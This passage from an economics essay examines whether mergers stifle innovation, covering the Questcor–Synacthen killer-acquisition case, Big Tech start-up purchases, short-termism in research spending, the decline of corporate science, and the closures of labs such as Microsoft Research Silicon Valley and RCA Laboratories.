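The best-documented legal case concerns the purchase of rights to a drug rather than of a whole company. The American drug maker Questcor sold Acthar, a hormone treatment for infantile spasms, a rare and serious seizure disorder in babies. It had bought Acthar in 2001 for $100,000 plus royalties, when a vial cost $40. By 2017 a vial cost more than $34,000, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2017).

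Doctors in Europe and Canada treated the same illness with Synacthen, a synthetic version of the hormone. Synacthen had never gone on sale as a treatment in the United States, and in 2011 its owner, Novartis, decided to sell the American rights. Three companies made formal offers and planned to sell Synacthen well below Acthar's price. Questcor's senior managers had recently questioned whether Synacthen was worth anything to them, but when Questcor learned in October 2012 that another company was trying to buy the drug, it immediately contacted Novartis. Questcor made its first offer after limited research and with only rough plans for the drug, and it won in June 2013 by guaranteeing much more money than the other bidders.

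Questcor agreed to pay at least $135 million, and the FTC expected the total to reach $300 million. Acthar's sales passed $1 billion in 2015, so even the larger sum was less than four months of revenue. As in the numerical example, the other bidders valued Synacthen for what it could earn, and Questcor could outbid them because it also had Acthar's profits to protect.

Mallinckrodt, which had bought Questcor in 2014, agreed in January 2017 to pay $100 million to settle the case. The FTC announced that the settlement also required Mallinckrodt to license Synacthen to another company for infantile spasms and a kidney disorder. No court ruled on the accusations, and Mallinckrodt continued to "strongly disagree" with them, according to American Pharmaceutical Review's *Mallinckrodt and FTC Resolve Questcor Matter*.

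The new owner, Mallinckrodt, continued to develop Synacthen under the name MNK-1411 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, and was still doing so when it announced that it had transferred the licence (Mallinckrodt, 2017). It ended the Duchenne trial in December 2019. The company listed the target of 132 patients among its reasons in a statement published by the Muscular Dystrophy Association, *Mallinckrodt Pharmaceuticals Releases Statement to DMD Community* (2019).

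Questcor had said from the start that it wanted Synacthen for diseases Acthar did not treat. The FTC replied that Questcor could have tested Acthar for those diseases instead. Whoever is right, a buyer can keep a drug from competing with its own product while still researching the drug for another use. A database of development events would probably count such a project as active, so Cunningham and colleagues' method could miss it.

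It is uncertain how much American patients lost, because Synacthen still needed clinical trials and might not have won approval. Acthar has since gained a competitor in Purified Cortrophin Gel, whose main rival is Acthar, according to Quartz. ANI Pharmaceuticals (2026) reported sales of $347.8 million for the gel in 2025. A company can't buy every possible competitor, but delaying competition by several years can be worth far more than it costs to buy one.

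### Discontinued technology products

Large technology companies often buy start-ups. In *Tech Giants and Startup Acquisitions*, Bottan and Gautier counted 362 acquisitions by Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft between 2015 and 2023, more than three a month. The typical target was a young start-up.

Gautier and Lamesch (2021), in *Mergers in the digital economy*, studied 175 companies that the same five buyers acquired between 2015 and 2017. In most cases, the buyer stopped offering the product under its original name, especially when the target was very young. The buyer may have been disappointed with the product, wanted the start-up's technology and research from the beginning, or wanted to remove a threat. Gautier and Lamesch could not tell these reasons apart with their data.

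An earlier version, *Mergers in the Digital Economy*, did look for possible killer acquisitions and found only one candidate in its sample. It concluded that the five companies mostly used acquisitions as a substitute for their own research. But that count depends on judging which targets could have grown into competitors, which is very difficult when a company is two or three years old. The published version is less reassuring and calls for stricter control of these deals.

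Affeldt and Kesler found a lower rate of closure in a study of mobile apps. According to Gautier in *Big Tech Acquisitions And The Ghost Products*, they found that half of the acquired apps on Google's app store disappeared and that the surviving ones collected more data about their users.

Research can continue after its product is discontinued. Suppose a large company buys a start-up that sells an app for removing background noise from phone calls. The buyer closes the app and moves the engineers to its own video-call service, where they continue the same work for many more users. A list of products would show the app as closed. If the buyer instead kept selling the app but moved the engineers to advertising, the list would show the app as still on sale even though the research had ended.

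Drug research concerns a particular molecule and usually stops when the company drops it. Software research is easier to move between products, so patents and the later careers of the staff are better guides to what happened to it than the closure of a product. The fall in start-ups' patents that Berger and colleagues found suggests that some of the research does end.

A buyer can also do harm by acquiring a start-up that was never a potential competitor. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models a company that buys a start-up for its staff and closes the business. The deal can be wasteful because one reason to hire the staff is to stop a rival from getting them. They stay employed, but they may be less useful at the buyer than they were at the start-up or would have been at the rival.

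Ivaldi, Petit and Unekbas looked more closely at a small number of acquisitions by large technology companies that the European Commission had investigated, and found no support for the killer theory. None of the targets' products disappeared, and the researchers saw no weakening of competitors or fall in innovation afterwards. But this sample is unlikely to include killer acquisitions, because a buyer under investigation has good reason to keep the product going, and the sample excludes the small start-ups that regulators never review.

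### Projects that their owners could not finance

Some of the projects that buyers stop would have died anyway, and buyers also finish some that would otherwise never have reached the market. *Shelving or developing?* (Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino, 2020) presents a model in which investors refuse to fund some worthwhile projects because they worry that a founder with little personal money at stake won't work hard enough. As a result, a start-up with few assets cannot raise the money for development.

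Suppose the start-up in the earlier example cannot raise the 50 it needs. If the established company buys the project and stops it, patients lose nothing, because the start-up could not have finished the drug. Now suppose the two drugs are different enough for one owner to earn 155 from both. Finishing the new drug would add 55 to the established company's profit and cost 50, so the company would finish it, and patients would get a drug they otherwise would not have had. If the start-up did have the money, the same purchase would only remove a competitor.

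The argument is serious, since many small drug companies do lack the money for late-stage trials. But it does not help Questcor much, because the FTC said all three other bidders had the finance and expertise to develop Synacthen.

Fumagalli and colleagues nevertheless recommend a strict merger policy. A start-up that can fund its own project will not sell it for less than it is worth to the start-up (10 in the original example), but one that cannot raise the money will accept less. If regulators block purchases at high prices, buyers will look for start-ups that have no other way to continue. In the model, a more lenient policy is better only when several conditions hold at once, including that start-ups have severe difficulty raising money and that the products compete only weakly. Fumagalli, Motta and Tarantino (2022) kept the recommendation in a later version, even though it means blocking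 some expensive purchases that, once proposed, would benefit consumers.

This rule would be hard to apply because regulators would have to know what each project was worth to its owner. The American reporting threshold is a poor substitute because it depends on the total size of the deal. A buyer can pay far more than a project could earn on its own and still stay below $200 million.

Phillips and Zhdanov's argument about the hope of being bought also applies to killer acquisitions. If the buyer and the start-up in the original example split the gain equally, the start-up would receive 25 for a project worth 10 to it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore leave open whether these deals reduce innovation overall, although they doubt that such deals are a good way to encourage it. Founders can get the extra 15 only if their project threatens an existing product, so the prospect of a sale may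 lead them to develop close copies of existing drugs instead of new kinds of treatment.

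## Is long-horizon research cut before other research?

Companies that run short of money tend to cut research before development. Large American companies also pulled back from scientific research between 1980 and 2006, for reasons that seem to go well beyond a shortage of money. Economists know much less about whether mergers have a similar effect. In one large study, acquired companies published about a third fewer scientific papers after the deal but patented as much as before, as one would expect if buyers cut long-horizon research first. That study had no comparison group, so the argument that mergers lead to such cuts still rests largely on how companies behave in general.

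### What a distant payoff is worth

Companies discount future income, meaning that they count money received later as worth less than money received today. If a company discounts at 8% a year, 100 received after *n* years is worth 100 / 1.08ⁿ now. A higher rate hurts distant projects far more than near ones:

| | Value today at 8% | Value today at 12% | Loss from the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
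| 100 received in 3 years | 79.4 | 71.2 | 10% |
| 100 received in 15 years | 31.5 | 18.3 | 42% |

Suppose each project costs 25 today. At a discount rate of 8% the company should do both, but at 12% it should do only the first. A merger could have this effect if the buyer has borrowed heavily and now pays more to raise money, or if it demands a higher return from projects than the target did. Managers who have nothing against long-horizon research can apply the same rule to every project and still cancel mostly those with distant payoffs.

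Dropping the distant project is sensible if the company's cost of capital is 12%. Economists call it short-termism when managers discount the future more heavily than the owners' interests justify. If investors would accept an 8% return, a manager who used 12% would reject a project worth 6.5 more than it cost. An outside observer could not tell this short-termism from a sensible decision to drop the project.

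### Companies under financial pressure

The best-known evidence of short-termism comes from a survey that John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal published in 2005. They asked about 400 financial executives what they would do if their company seemed likely to miss an earnings target. About 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. More than half said they would delay a new project even if doing so cost the company some of its value.

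Research is convenient to cut because American accounting rules make companies deduct most research spending from profit immediately, whereas they spread the cost of a machine over its working life. But the survey grouped research with advertising and maintenance, so some executives may have been thinking only of advertising. It also didn't ask which research they would cut first.

Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Research and/or Development?*, could examine this directly because their American census data record research and development separately. They studied the 2008 financial crisis, when borrowing suddenly became difficult, and compared companies by how much debt they needed to refinance. Companies had mostly taken on that debt years earlier, so its due date probably had little to do with how promising their research was.

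The companies that needed to refinance cut R&D by more, and nearly all of the cut came from basic and applied research rather than development. Their patent output, weighted by citations, fell only after three to five years, so a manager who checked the results a year after the cuts would not have seen the damage.

Rivalry seems to be part of the explanation. Mezzanotti and Simcoe conclude that companies protect development because cutting it could put them behind a competitor. Companies did reduce development when others with similar technology also had to refinance. A later version of the paper, Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024), adds that research and development differ in how costly they are to adjust.

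This is good evidence about financial pressure, but it may not carry over to mergers. If two close rivals merge, each loses a competitor that gave it a reason to protect development, so the merged company might cut development too. A merger with heavy debt and no overlapping products would be closer to the 2008 case. *Did financial frictions stifle R&D investment in Europe during the great recession?* finds that European companies that had trouble raising money also cut R&D more when credit was tight, but it doesn't separate research from development.

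### Cancer trials

It is hard to prove that companies avoid projects because they are slow, since slow projects are often also more difficult. Budish, Roin and Williams (2015), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, separated the two factors in cancer research. To show that a drug prolongs life, a trial normally has to continue until enough patients have died, which takes longer with early cancers than with advanced ones. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, one followed patients with advanced disease for about a year, and the other followed patients with early disease for about nine years.

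Companies ran more trials for cancers that kill quickly and fewer for early cancers and prevention. Budish and colleagues consider two reasons why slow trials might deter companies, short-termism and the fixed length of patents. A patent normally lasts 20 years from filing, so if a company files just before human trials begin, a 3-year trial leaves 17 years of protected sales and a 15-year trial leaves 5. Even a perfectly patient company would have less than a third as long to earn back its money on the drug with the longer trial.

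Two findings by Budish and colleagues suggest that companies avoided early cancers because the trials took longer, not because the science was harder. The first concerns blood cancers such as leukaemia, where doctors can often use blood tests to judge whether a treatment is working. Regulators accept some of these tests in place of survival, so a trial can be short even if the patients live for many years. Companies did not neglect longer-lived patients with these cancers. The second finding is that publicly funded trials leaned less towards short projects than company trials did. If early cancers were harder to treat, public researchers should have avoided them just as much.

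Both comparisons have weaknesses. Blood cancers differ from solid tumours in other ways, and public funders may deliberately pay for what companies neglect. But the weaknesses are different and the comparisons point to the same conclusion, so trial length probably does matter. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost nearly 900,000 years of life because companies neglected slow projects.

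The study gives no direct reason to expect cuts after a merger, because a merger does not lengthen trials or shorten patents. But much of the loss consisted of projects that no company ever started, which a count of cancelled projects would not include.

### The decline of corporate science

The broadest evidence on long-horizon research comes from listed American companies, most of which researchers selected for reasons other than a merger. *The decline of science in corporate R&D* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2018) matched about 452,000 scientific papers to more than 4,000 companies that did R&D and held at least one patent between 1980 and 2006. Over that period, the average number of papers from companies that published fell by about 60%, while the average number of patents roughly doubled.

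Part of the fall came from new companies that published little. But companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also cut back, by about 25% per decade. The drop was mainly in the kind of paper that other scientists cite most, while papers in the least influential quarter of journals hardly declined. Drug and energy companies published more papers overall, but fewer in the most influential journals.

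IBM's record shows why these figures need careful interpretation. Its scientists published 594 papers in 1981, 1,212 in 1992 and 602 in 2006. Its patents rose from 853 to 3,626 between 1992 and 2006. In 1989, IBM began requiring its scientists to earn 25% to 50% of their performance points through patents, so some of them may have stopped writing papers without changing what they studied. IBM also made its research units more commercial in those years, and we can't tell from the count of papers how much of the fall came from each change.

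*Killing the Golden Goose?* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that the number of company papers fell in basic science journals but not in the most applied ones. If companies had merely become more secretive, they should have held back applied findings first, since those are the most useful to competitors. Secrecy is therefore unlikely to explain most of the decline, though the test covered only about 40% of the papers.

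Spending figures partly support the idea that companies cut long-horizon research first. Basic and applied research fell from 28% of American companies' R&D in 1985 to 21% in 2009. But total spending on research grew by about half between 1993 and 2015, while development spending doubled, according to a chart in NBER's *Financial Stress Can Squeeze the 'R' Out of R&D*.

Investors also came to value science less. Arora and colleagues estimated that, at companies with established research programmes, each paper was associated with about $900,000 of stock market value in the 1980s and about $295,000 by the end of the 1990s. The value of patents did not fall. The decline for papers suggests that companies cut research because they expected to gain less from doing science themselves, not because it had become more expensive. Higher research costs should have made their existing knowledge more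 valuable, much as old houses gain value when building costs rise.

Companies became less willing to do scientific research themselves, but they still found its results useful. Their patents cited scientific papers at least as often as before, and the cited papers were no older.

### Why companies gained less from their own science

One reason companies cut scientific research may be that rivals were using more of it. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) tracked which patents cited 800,000 company papers published between 1980 and 2015. Companies published more when their own patents used their research and less when rivals' patents did. In 1990, a company's own patents and its rivals' patents were about equally likely to cite its research. By 2015, rivals' patents were twice as likely to cite it as the company's own, according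 to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021).

In a 2020 manuscript, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer estimate that when rivals' citations to a company's papers rose by 10%, the company later published about 1.4% fewer papers. The estimate uses differences in tax credits between American states, which affect how much rivals patent but should not affect the quality of the company's own science. The researchers roughly calculate that the growth in rivals' use of companies' research, minus the growth in companies' own use of it, could account for up to 40% of the fall in papers, but they do not claim to have proved that rivals' use caused the fall.

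This explanation gives a reason to doubt that mergers harm long-horizon research. If a company merges with a rival that uses its science, the spillover stays inside the merged company, as in the earlier example of the two labs. This effect should be stronger for research than for development, because companies can usually protect a finished invention with a patent.

A second suspected cause is that companies have narrowed their range of businesses. The economist Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that basic research suits companies with many lines of business, because they are more likely to have a use for its results. Arora and colleagues found that companies whose sales became concentrated in fewer industries also published fewer papers. A merger between companies in different businesses widens the range, so by this reasoning it should encourage basic research. But Seru found that targets in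 such mergers produced patents that were less novel, which suggests that a wide range of businesses doesn't help if the head office keeps moving money between them.

Stock market pressure is a less convincing explanation for the long decline. In Europe, the number of papers fell about as fast at private companies as at listed ones between 1997 and 2007. If quarterly earnings targets were the main cause, the listed companies should have cut back faster. Arora and colleagues say that this rules out short-termism from stock markets, but that goes too far, because private owners can also be impatient and may copy listed competitors.

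Competition from abroad may also have contributed. American companies in industries that faced a sharp rise in Chinese imports published less and spent less on R&D, but patented more. However, the value of science began to decline before most of that trade, and Chinese manufacturers might have found it easier to enter industries that had run out of big ideas.

### After an acquisition

Arora and colleagues' 2018 study also contains the most direct evidence on mergers. It examined the prices paid in nearly 27,000 acquisitions. In the earlier half of the period, a target whose scientists had published 10% more papers sold for about 1.7% more, after allowing for its patents and assets. In the later half, papers made no measurable difference to the price, while patents kept their value. Only 836 of the targets had published anything, so these estimates depend on a small part of the sample.

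The researchers then counted the targets' papers and patents in the three years before each deal and the three years after:

| Year of the acquisition | Papers after the deal | Patents after the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–1996 | No decline | Rose |
| 1997–2004 | Fell by about a third | No change |

If the later buyers had dismissed the targets' scientists or cut back all of their work, patents should have fallen as well as papers. When a target disappeared as a separate unit, Arora and colleagues tried to keep track of its scientists by searching the buyer's papers for authors who had previously published at the target.

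The main weakness is the lack of a comparison with similar companies that nobody bought. Most companies were publishing fewer papers anyway. If the targets' output had declined at the same rate as that of established research companies, about 25% per decade, it would have fallen by roughly 10% between the middle of the first three years and the middle of the last three, which is less than a third of the actual drop. But many targets were young companies, which might have published less under any owner once they turned to making a product. Scientists who left for a university may also have continued the same research there, where it would no longer count toward the company's output.

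The typical target was also very different from a large corporate laboratory. The figures imply that it published less than one paper a year before the acquisition. A buyer that loses interest in a start-up's occasional papers might treat a laboratory of several hundred scientists differently.

Other merger studies offer scattered support. Arora and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Giovanni Valentini, which found that buyers of medical device and photographic equipment companies concentrated more on short-term results after deals made between 1988 and 1996. The drug merger studies by Ornaghi and by Bonaime and Wang also fit a shift towards quicker results. Ornaghi found that patents fell further than spending, while Bonaime and Wang found new uses for old medicines but no increase in new drugs.

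But buyers don't treat every target alike. *When do acquirers invest in the R&D assets of acquired science-based firms*, a set of case studies of British biopharmaceutical companies, found that later investment in the target's projects depended on how the two companies' technologies fitted together and on whether each company was better at discovering or developing drugs. A buyer that is good at running trials but short of new ideas has a reason to keep the target's early research, even if it generally avoids long projects.

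No study seems to have split a merged company's cuts by type of research and compared them with cuts at similar independent companies, though census data like those Mezzanotti and Simcoe used would make this possible. The claim that mergers cut long-horizon research first is therefore still an inference. It is reasonable for deals that leave the buyer with heavy debts, where the evidence from 2008 applies most closely, but much weaker for a merger between two solvent companies that use each other's science.

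### Did universities and start-ups take over?

Some economists see the decline of corporate science as a sensible division of labour, in which universities make discoveries, start-ups turn them into inventions, and large companies develop and sell the products. On this view, a large company that closes its basic research programme after a merger may lose little, because it can buy what it needs later.

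There is a good deal of evidence that companies now work this way. In a survey of more than 6,000 American companies by Arora, Wesley Cohen and John Walsh, 49% of those that had innovated between 2007 and 2009 said their most important new product came from an outside source. Universities, start-ups and other technology specialists supplied only 17% of the inventions, but these were the most valuable. Companies with more than 10,000 employees paid for 73% of American business R&D in 1985 and 51% in 2008.

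Universities may have helped cause the decline in corporate research. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, found that inventions from universities and public institutes replaced companies' own inventions and reduced their demand for internal research. University-trained scientists did help companies innovate, but companies responded little or not at all to published knowledge by itself. This last result is a problem for the division of labour between universities and companies, because a discovery may go unused if no company has the people to apply it.

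An essay published by Caixin (2019) argues that university research is also smaller in scale than corporate research, less directed at a practical goal and often confined to one discipline. It therefore tends to produce insights that someone else has to develop before they are useful. Start-ups can do some of this work, but they need to show results before their money runs out. If buyers no longer pay for scientific ability, as the acquisition prices suggest, a start-up has to turn its research into a patent or product before it can sell itself, and some founders will decide not to start.

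Large laboratories and small companies may also depend on each other. In a 2014 study, Ajay Agrawal and colleagues found that regions with many small laboratories were more innovative if they also had at least one large one, apparently because people left the large laboratory to start companies. If so, closing the large laboratory would mean fewer of the start-ups that were supposed to replace it.

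Many companies never stopped doing research. American businesses funded about $85 billion of basic and applied research in 2017, or 43% of the national total. The companies most likely to keep publishing were those whose patents drew on their own recent papers. A research group that other departments rely on may therefore be safer after a merger than one whose work is admired mainly outside the company.

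Concentrated industries don't always neglect science, either. In *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2021) studied American companies in the 1920s and 1930s, when many famous corporate laboratories were growing. Large companies in industries with few competitors were especially likely to invest in research, and those that did produced more novel patents and had high stock market values. They invested most in the sciences where American universities lagged behind, because nobody else could supply the knowledge they needed.

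## Why did well-known corporate labs close?

Several of America's most famous corporate laboratories have closed, shrunk or changed hands, usually after a recent merger. In some cases the merger clearly mattered, as when General Electric gave RCA's laboratory away less than a year after buying the company. In others it may have been a coincidence. Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley laboratory during layoffs that followed a large acquisition, but the lab was unconnected to the business Microsoft had bought.

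The table sorts five cases by how well a merger explains what happened, starting with the clearest.

| Laboratory | Deal | What happened to the lab | Does a merger explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCA Laboratories | General Electric bought RCA in 1986 | General Electric gave it to a non-profit institute in 1987 | Largely |
| Digital's Systems Research Center | Compaq bought Digital in 1998, and Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq in 2002 | Compaq kept it, and Hewlett-Packard combined it with other labs | Largely, for the last step |
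| DuPont's central research | DuPont agreed to merge with Dow in December 2015 | DuPont cut and reorganized it within weeks | Partly, but investors were already demanding cuts |
| Bell Labs | AT&T broke up in 1984, and the lab's later owner merged with Alcatel in 2006 | It shrank over two decades and gave up basic physics in 2008 | Perhaps for 2008, but not for the earlier decline |
| Microsoft Research Silicon Valley | Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business in 2014 | Microsoft closed it that September | Not on the public evidence |

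### Microsoft Research Silicon Valley

Microsoft opened its Silicon Valley research lab in Mountain View, California, in August 2001. Co-founder Roy Levin led it until it closed, according to his Microsoft Research staff profile, *Roy Levin*. The lab mainly studied distributed computing, in which many computers work on one task even when some fail. It also worked on privacy, security, internet search and related theory, according to CRA's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley and MSR’s Letter to the Academic Community* (2014).

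In *A Perspective on Computing Research Management*, Levin (2007) wrote that the lab's researchers, then numbering 40, chose their own topics. The lab had no departments, so everyone reported to Levin, and a project went ahead only if the person proposing it could persuade enough colleagues to join. Microsoft Research put advancing the field ahead of helping the company's products, which Levin acknowledged was unusual for a corporate laboratory. He argued that Microsoft could also buy new technology, but only what other organizations had chosen to develop and were willing to sell.

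These arrangements suited long-term research, but they may also have made the lab easier to close, because few product teams would have had to stop work immediately.

Microsoft used some of the lab's best-known results but not others. In 2006, Cynthia Dwork and her team established the field of differential privacy, in which a computer adds enough random noise to published statistics that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Microsoft did not use the technique, but Apple and Google were adopting it a decade later, according to *The Greek Tragedy of Industrial Computing Research Labs* (Singer and Malkhi, 2017). Microsoft did use the lab's method of storing data across many machines so that a lost piece can be rebuilt from only a few others.

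Another project, Dryad, let programmers split a large computation across many machines more flexibly than earlier systems allowed. Bailis (2014), in *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved*, called Dryad and its companion DryadLINQ "hugely influential". Leslie Lamport, a researcher at the lab, received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in March 2014.

Six months later, on 18 September, the staff woke to an email calling them to a meeting with Microsoft's vice-president for research. Most of them received notice at 10 that morning, according to Singer and Dahlia Malkhi, who was a researcher at the lab. The lab closed the next day.

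Estimates of the Silicon Valley lab's size range from 50 to 75 researchers. Levin's profile gives about 65, which is probably the best figure because he ran the lab. Microsoft told reporters that it was cutting about 50 positions and moving some of the work to its labs in Redmond, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and New York, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft Research closing Silicon Valley lab latest cuts*. The two numbers are compatible because Microsoft offered some of the researchers jobs elsewhere in Microsoft Research, as CIO's *Microsoft boards up research lab amid more layoffs* reported.

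### Did the Nokia purchase cause the closure?

Microsoft agreed to buy Nokia's phone business in September 2013 and completed the purchase in April 2014. That July, its new chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced up to 18,000 job cuts. Nadella (2014) wrote in the memo *Starting to Evolve Our Organization and Culture* that the cuts were mainly meant to combine Nokia's phone business with Microsoft and simplify how the company worked. He expected about 12,500 of them to come from the Nokia side. He did not mention the Silicon Valley lab.

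Microsoft had founded the lab itself rather than acquiring it, and had run it for 13 years. The researchers there did not work on phones. Microsoft closed the lab five months after the Nokia deal, but that timing doesn't prove that the deal caused the closure.

The size of the cuts also suggests a different explanation. Microsoft had about 127,000 employees when Nadella announced the cuts, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100, Closes Research Lab* (2014), and roughly 25,000 to 30,000 of them had come from Nokia. These approximate figures give very different rates for the two parts of the company:

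| | Staff before the cuts | Jobs cut | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia's phone business | 25,000–30,000 | 12,500 | 42–50% |
| The rest of Microsoft | 97,000–102,000 | 5,500 | 5–6% |
| Microsoft Research (part of the rest) | About 1,050 | About 50 | 5% |

Microsoft Research lost about the same share of its staff as the rest of the company outside Nokia. This fits the explanation in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*, which Microsoft's research head, Harry Shum, wrote a month later. He said every part of the company had to take part in the job cuts. Research managers seem to have made their share of the cuts by closing one laboratory instead of trimming all 12.

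It is less clear why Microsoft chose this lab. The company told GeekWire that the closure was an "organizational consolidation", and MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Responds To Academic Research Community With An Open Letter* quotes the more specific phrase "consolidation of the west coast labs". Microsoft's largest laboratory was also on the west coast, at its headquarters in Redmond, so managers may have thought work would be easier to move there from this lab than from one in China or India. Shum described the decisions as complicated and painful but did not explain them.

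The Nokia purchase could still have contributed indirectly. A company already announcing 18,000 layoffs attracts little extra criticism by adding 50, so managers may have used the occasion to close a lab they already had doubts about. Debt is an unlikely cause, because Microsoft paid about $7 billion for the phone business and held more than $80 billion in cash and short-term investments. To show that the merger mattered, we would need evidence that Microsoft would have kept the lab open without it, and nobody has published any.

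A new chief executive's change of strategy can be enough to close a lab. A former IBM researcher wrote in Communications of the ACM that the closure was a reminder of the 1990s at IBM, when many of the best people left. IBM Research later focused mainly on the short-term needs of IBM's business units, even though no other company had bought IBM.

### The academics' letter and Microsoft's reply

On 14 October 2014, about 30 prominent computer scientists published an open letter to Shum and two other research executives. They complained that the dismissals were sudden and came at a bad time of year. Universities hire for the autumn, so a researcher dismissed in September might wait almost a year for an academic post, and few other companies supported the same kind of fundamental research. IEEE Spectrum's *Scientific Community Blasts Microsoft for Closing of Silicon Valley Lab* reported that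 the signatories said they could no longer recommend Microsoft as highly to their students. They asked Microsoft to help pay for temporary university places and to explain what it now wanted from industrial research.

Shum replied a week later that Microsoft Research still had more than 1,000 people and that the company's commitment to fundamental research remained "at a historically high level". He promised that Microsoft would join the effort to help the researchers, but gave no details.

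Matt Welsh, a former Harvard professor who then worked at Google, thought the letter was badly mistaken. In *You'll be fine in Silicon Valley*, Welsh (2014) pointed out that the closure affected about 75 people in an organization of more than 1,000, and that nearby companies were already recruiting them. He also argued that companies had found better ways to do research than running university-style laboratories, mainly by putting researchers close to products.

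A reader replied that a job at Google would not let these researchers continue the work they had spent years on. Welsh agreed that anyone who wanted to do academic-style research would probably have to go to a university. For long-horizon research, this concession matters more than the argument about unemployment, because a project can end for good even if its researchers find good jobs within weeks.

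The aftermath gives both sides some support. By early 2015 the researchers had found senior positions at technology companies and universities, according to Singer and Malkhi, but the group itself "was lost forever". This loss may have been larger than a list of projects would suggest, because the lab had relied on people from different fields working together without formal teams. In Windows on Theory's *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (2014), the theorist Omer Reingold credited colleagues outside theory with making him a more complete computer scientist. Researchers who scatter to different employers take their knowledge with them but can't easily recreate that kind of collaboration.

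Malkhi and several colleagues stayed together by joining a new research group at the software company VMware. Marcos Aguilera, who co-founded the group and had also worked for Microsoft, said that it grew to 40 researchers, as CRN's *10 Huge Broadcom-VMware Executive Exits In 2025* (2025) reported. The Microsoft lab had the same number in 2007.

### Digital's Systems Research Center

Levin had modelled the Microsoft lab on two others where he had worked. The first was the computer science laboratory at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), where researchers developed the laser printer, Ethernet networking and much of the modern personal computer. Bob Taylor ran the laboratory until he lost an internal power struggle. In 1984 he founded the second lab, the Systems Research Center, nearby for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and about a dozen PARC researchers followed him.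 Levin worked there from 1984 and became director when Taylor retired in 1996.

The center's researchers worked on computer hardware, programming languages and AltaVista, an early web search engine. Lamport, who worked there before joining Microsoft, developed a method called Paxos that lets a group of computers agree on a decision even if some of them stop working. He wrote it up around 1990, but no journal published it until 1998, the year Digital stopped being an independent company. Large internet companies later built essential systems on it.

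Digital was in serious trouble well before Compaq bought it. Between 1993 and 1998 it cut more than 60,000 jobs and closed plants. After the purchase, Compaq kept Digital's research center and put its own name on it. When Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq in 2002, it combined the center with its other laboratories and moved it to their site.

One likely reason for the difference is that Hewlett-Packard already had a large laboratory in the same city and could save money by combining the two, whereas Compaq had done little research of its own. Cassiman and colleagues likewise found that merging companies cut research more when they had been doing the same kind of work. But we can't tell from the center's history how much research Hewlett-Packard stopped, because most of the center's staff could have continued their work at the other laboratory.

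By then Levin had already left. He started the Microsoft lab in August 2001, a month before Hewlett-Packard announced it would buy Compaq, so that merger can't easily explain his departure. Compaq's purchase of Digital might explain it, although that had happened three years earlier.

Taylor's researchers and their successors moved three times: from Xerox to Digital, from Digital's successor to Microsoft, and from Microsoft to VMware and elsewhere. Only the second move followed the sale of the company that owned the lab. The first came from a dispute between managers, and the third came from layoffs.

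### RCA and DuPont

RCA, which made radios and televisions and owned the broadcaster NBC, had one of the leading electronics laboratories in the world. Its researchers in Princeton, New Jersey, developed the American system for colour television and some of the first liquid crystal displays. General Electric bought RCA in 1986 for a little over $6 billion. In 1987, it gave the laboratory to SRI International, a non-profit research institute, and promised to buy about $250 million of research from it over five years.

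General Electric had less use for the laboratory than RCA had. It already had its own central laboratory, founded in 1900, and in 1987 it agreed to transfer its television business, including RCA's, to the French company Thomson. After that, General Electric no longer sold the products that RCA's researchers knew best. A general decline in corporate research would not have produced such a sudden change, so the merger is the best explanation.

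Even so, RCA might well have cut the laboratory if it had remained independent. In 1984 the company abandoned its video disc player, a product of many years of research, after losing more than half a billion dollars on it.

The researchers in Princeton kept working, and in the 1990s they helped develop the American standard for digital television, but their funding now came from customers instead of RCA. RCA could fund a display project for a decade because it expected to sell televisions at the end. A contract laboratory has to find a customer for each project, and customers usually want results sooner.

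**DuPont** is a harder case because the cuts came before the merger took effect. The chemical company began a programme of fundamental research in 1927, and within about eight years it had produced nylon and the synthetic rubber neoprene. In December 2015, DuPont agreed to merge with Dow and, on the same day, announced a plan to save $700 million a year, partly by cutting about a tenth of its staff. Within weeks it had cut its central research organization and combined what was left with its engineers.

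The two companies did not complete the merger until August 2017, so a before-and-after study that used that date would miss the cuts.

The merger may have mattered even at this early stage. Dow and DuPont planned to combine and then split into three companies, one each for agriculture, materials and specialty products. Richard Nelson argued that basic research suits companies with many lines of business. If he was right, a central laboratory makes less sense in a company about to split, because none of the three successors would want to pay for discoveries that mostly helped the other two.

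But DuPont was under pressure before it agreed to merge. The investment firm Trian, led by Nelson Peltz, had campaigned since 2014 for lower costs and a break-up. Shareholders narrowly rejected Trian's candidates for the board in May 2015, and the chief executive left that October. This pressure probably encouraged both the merger and the research cuts. If so, DuPont might have made many of the cuts without the merger.

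Some of DuPont's other research moved to a new owner because of the merger. The European Commission made DuPont sell a large part of its pesticide business, including most of the business's research organization, to the chemical company FMC so that the research would continue in competition with the merged company.

### Bell Labs

Bell Labs belonged to AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system and made its equipment. Researchers there invented the transistor in 1947 and later developed the Unix operating system. AT&T could afford this research because it was a regulated monopoly. Regulators set its prices to cover its costs, including research, so telephone customers paid for much of Bell Labs' work through their bills.

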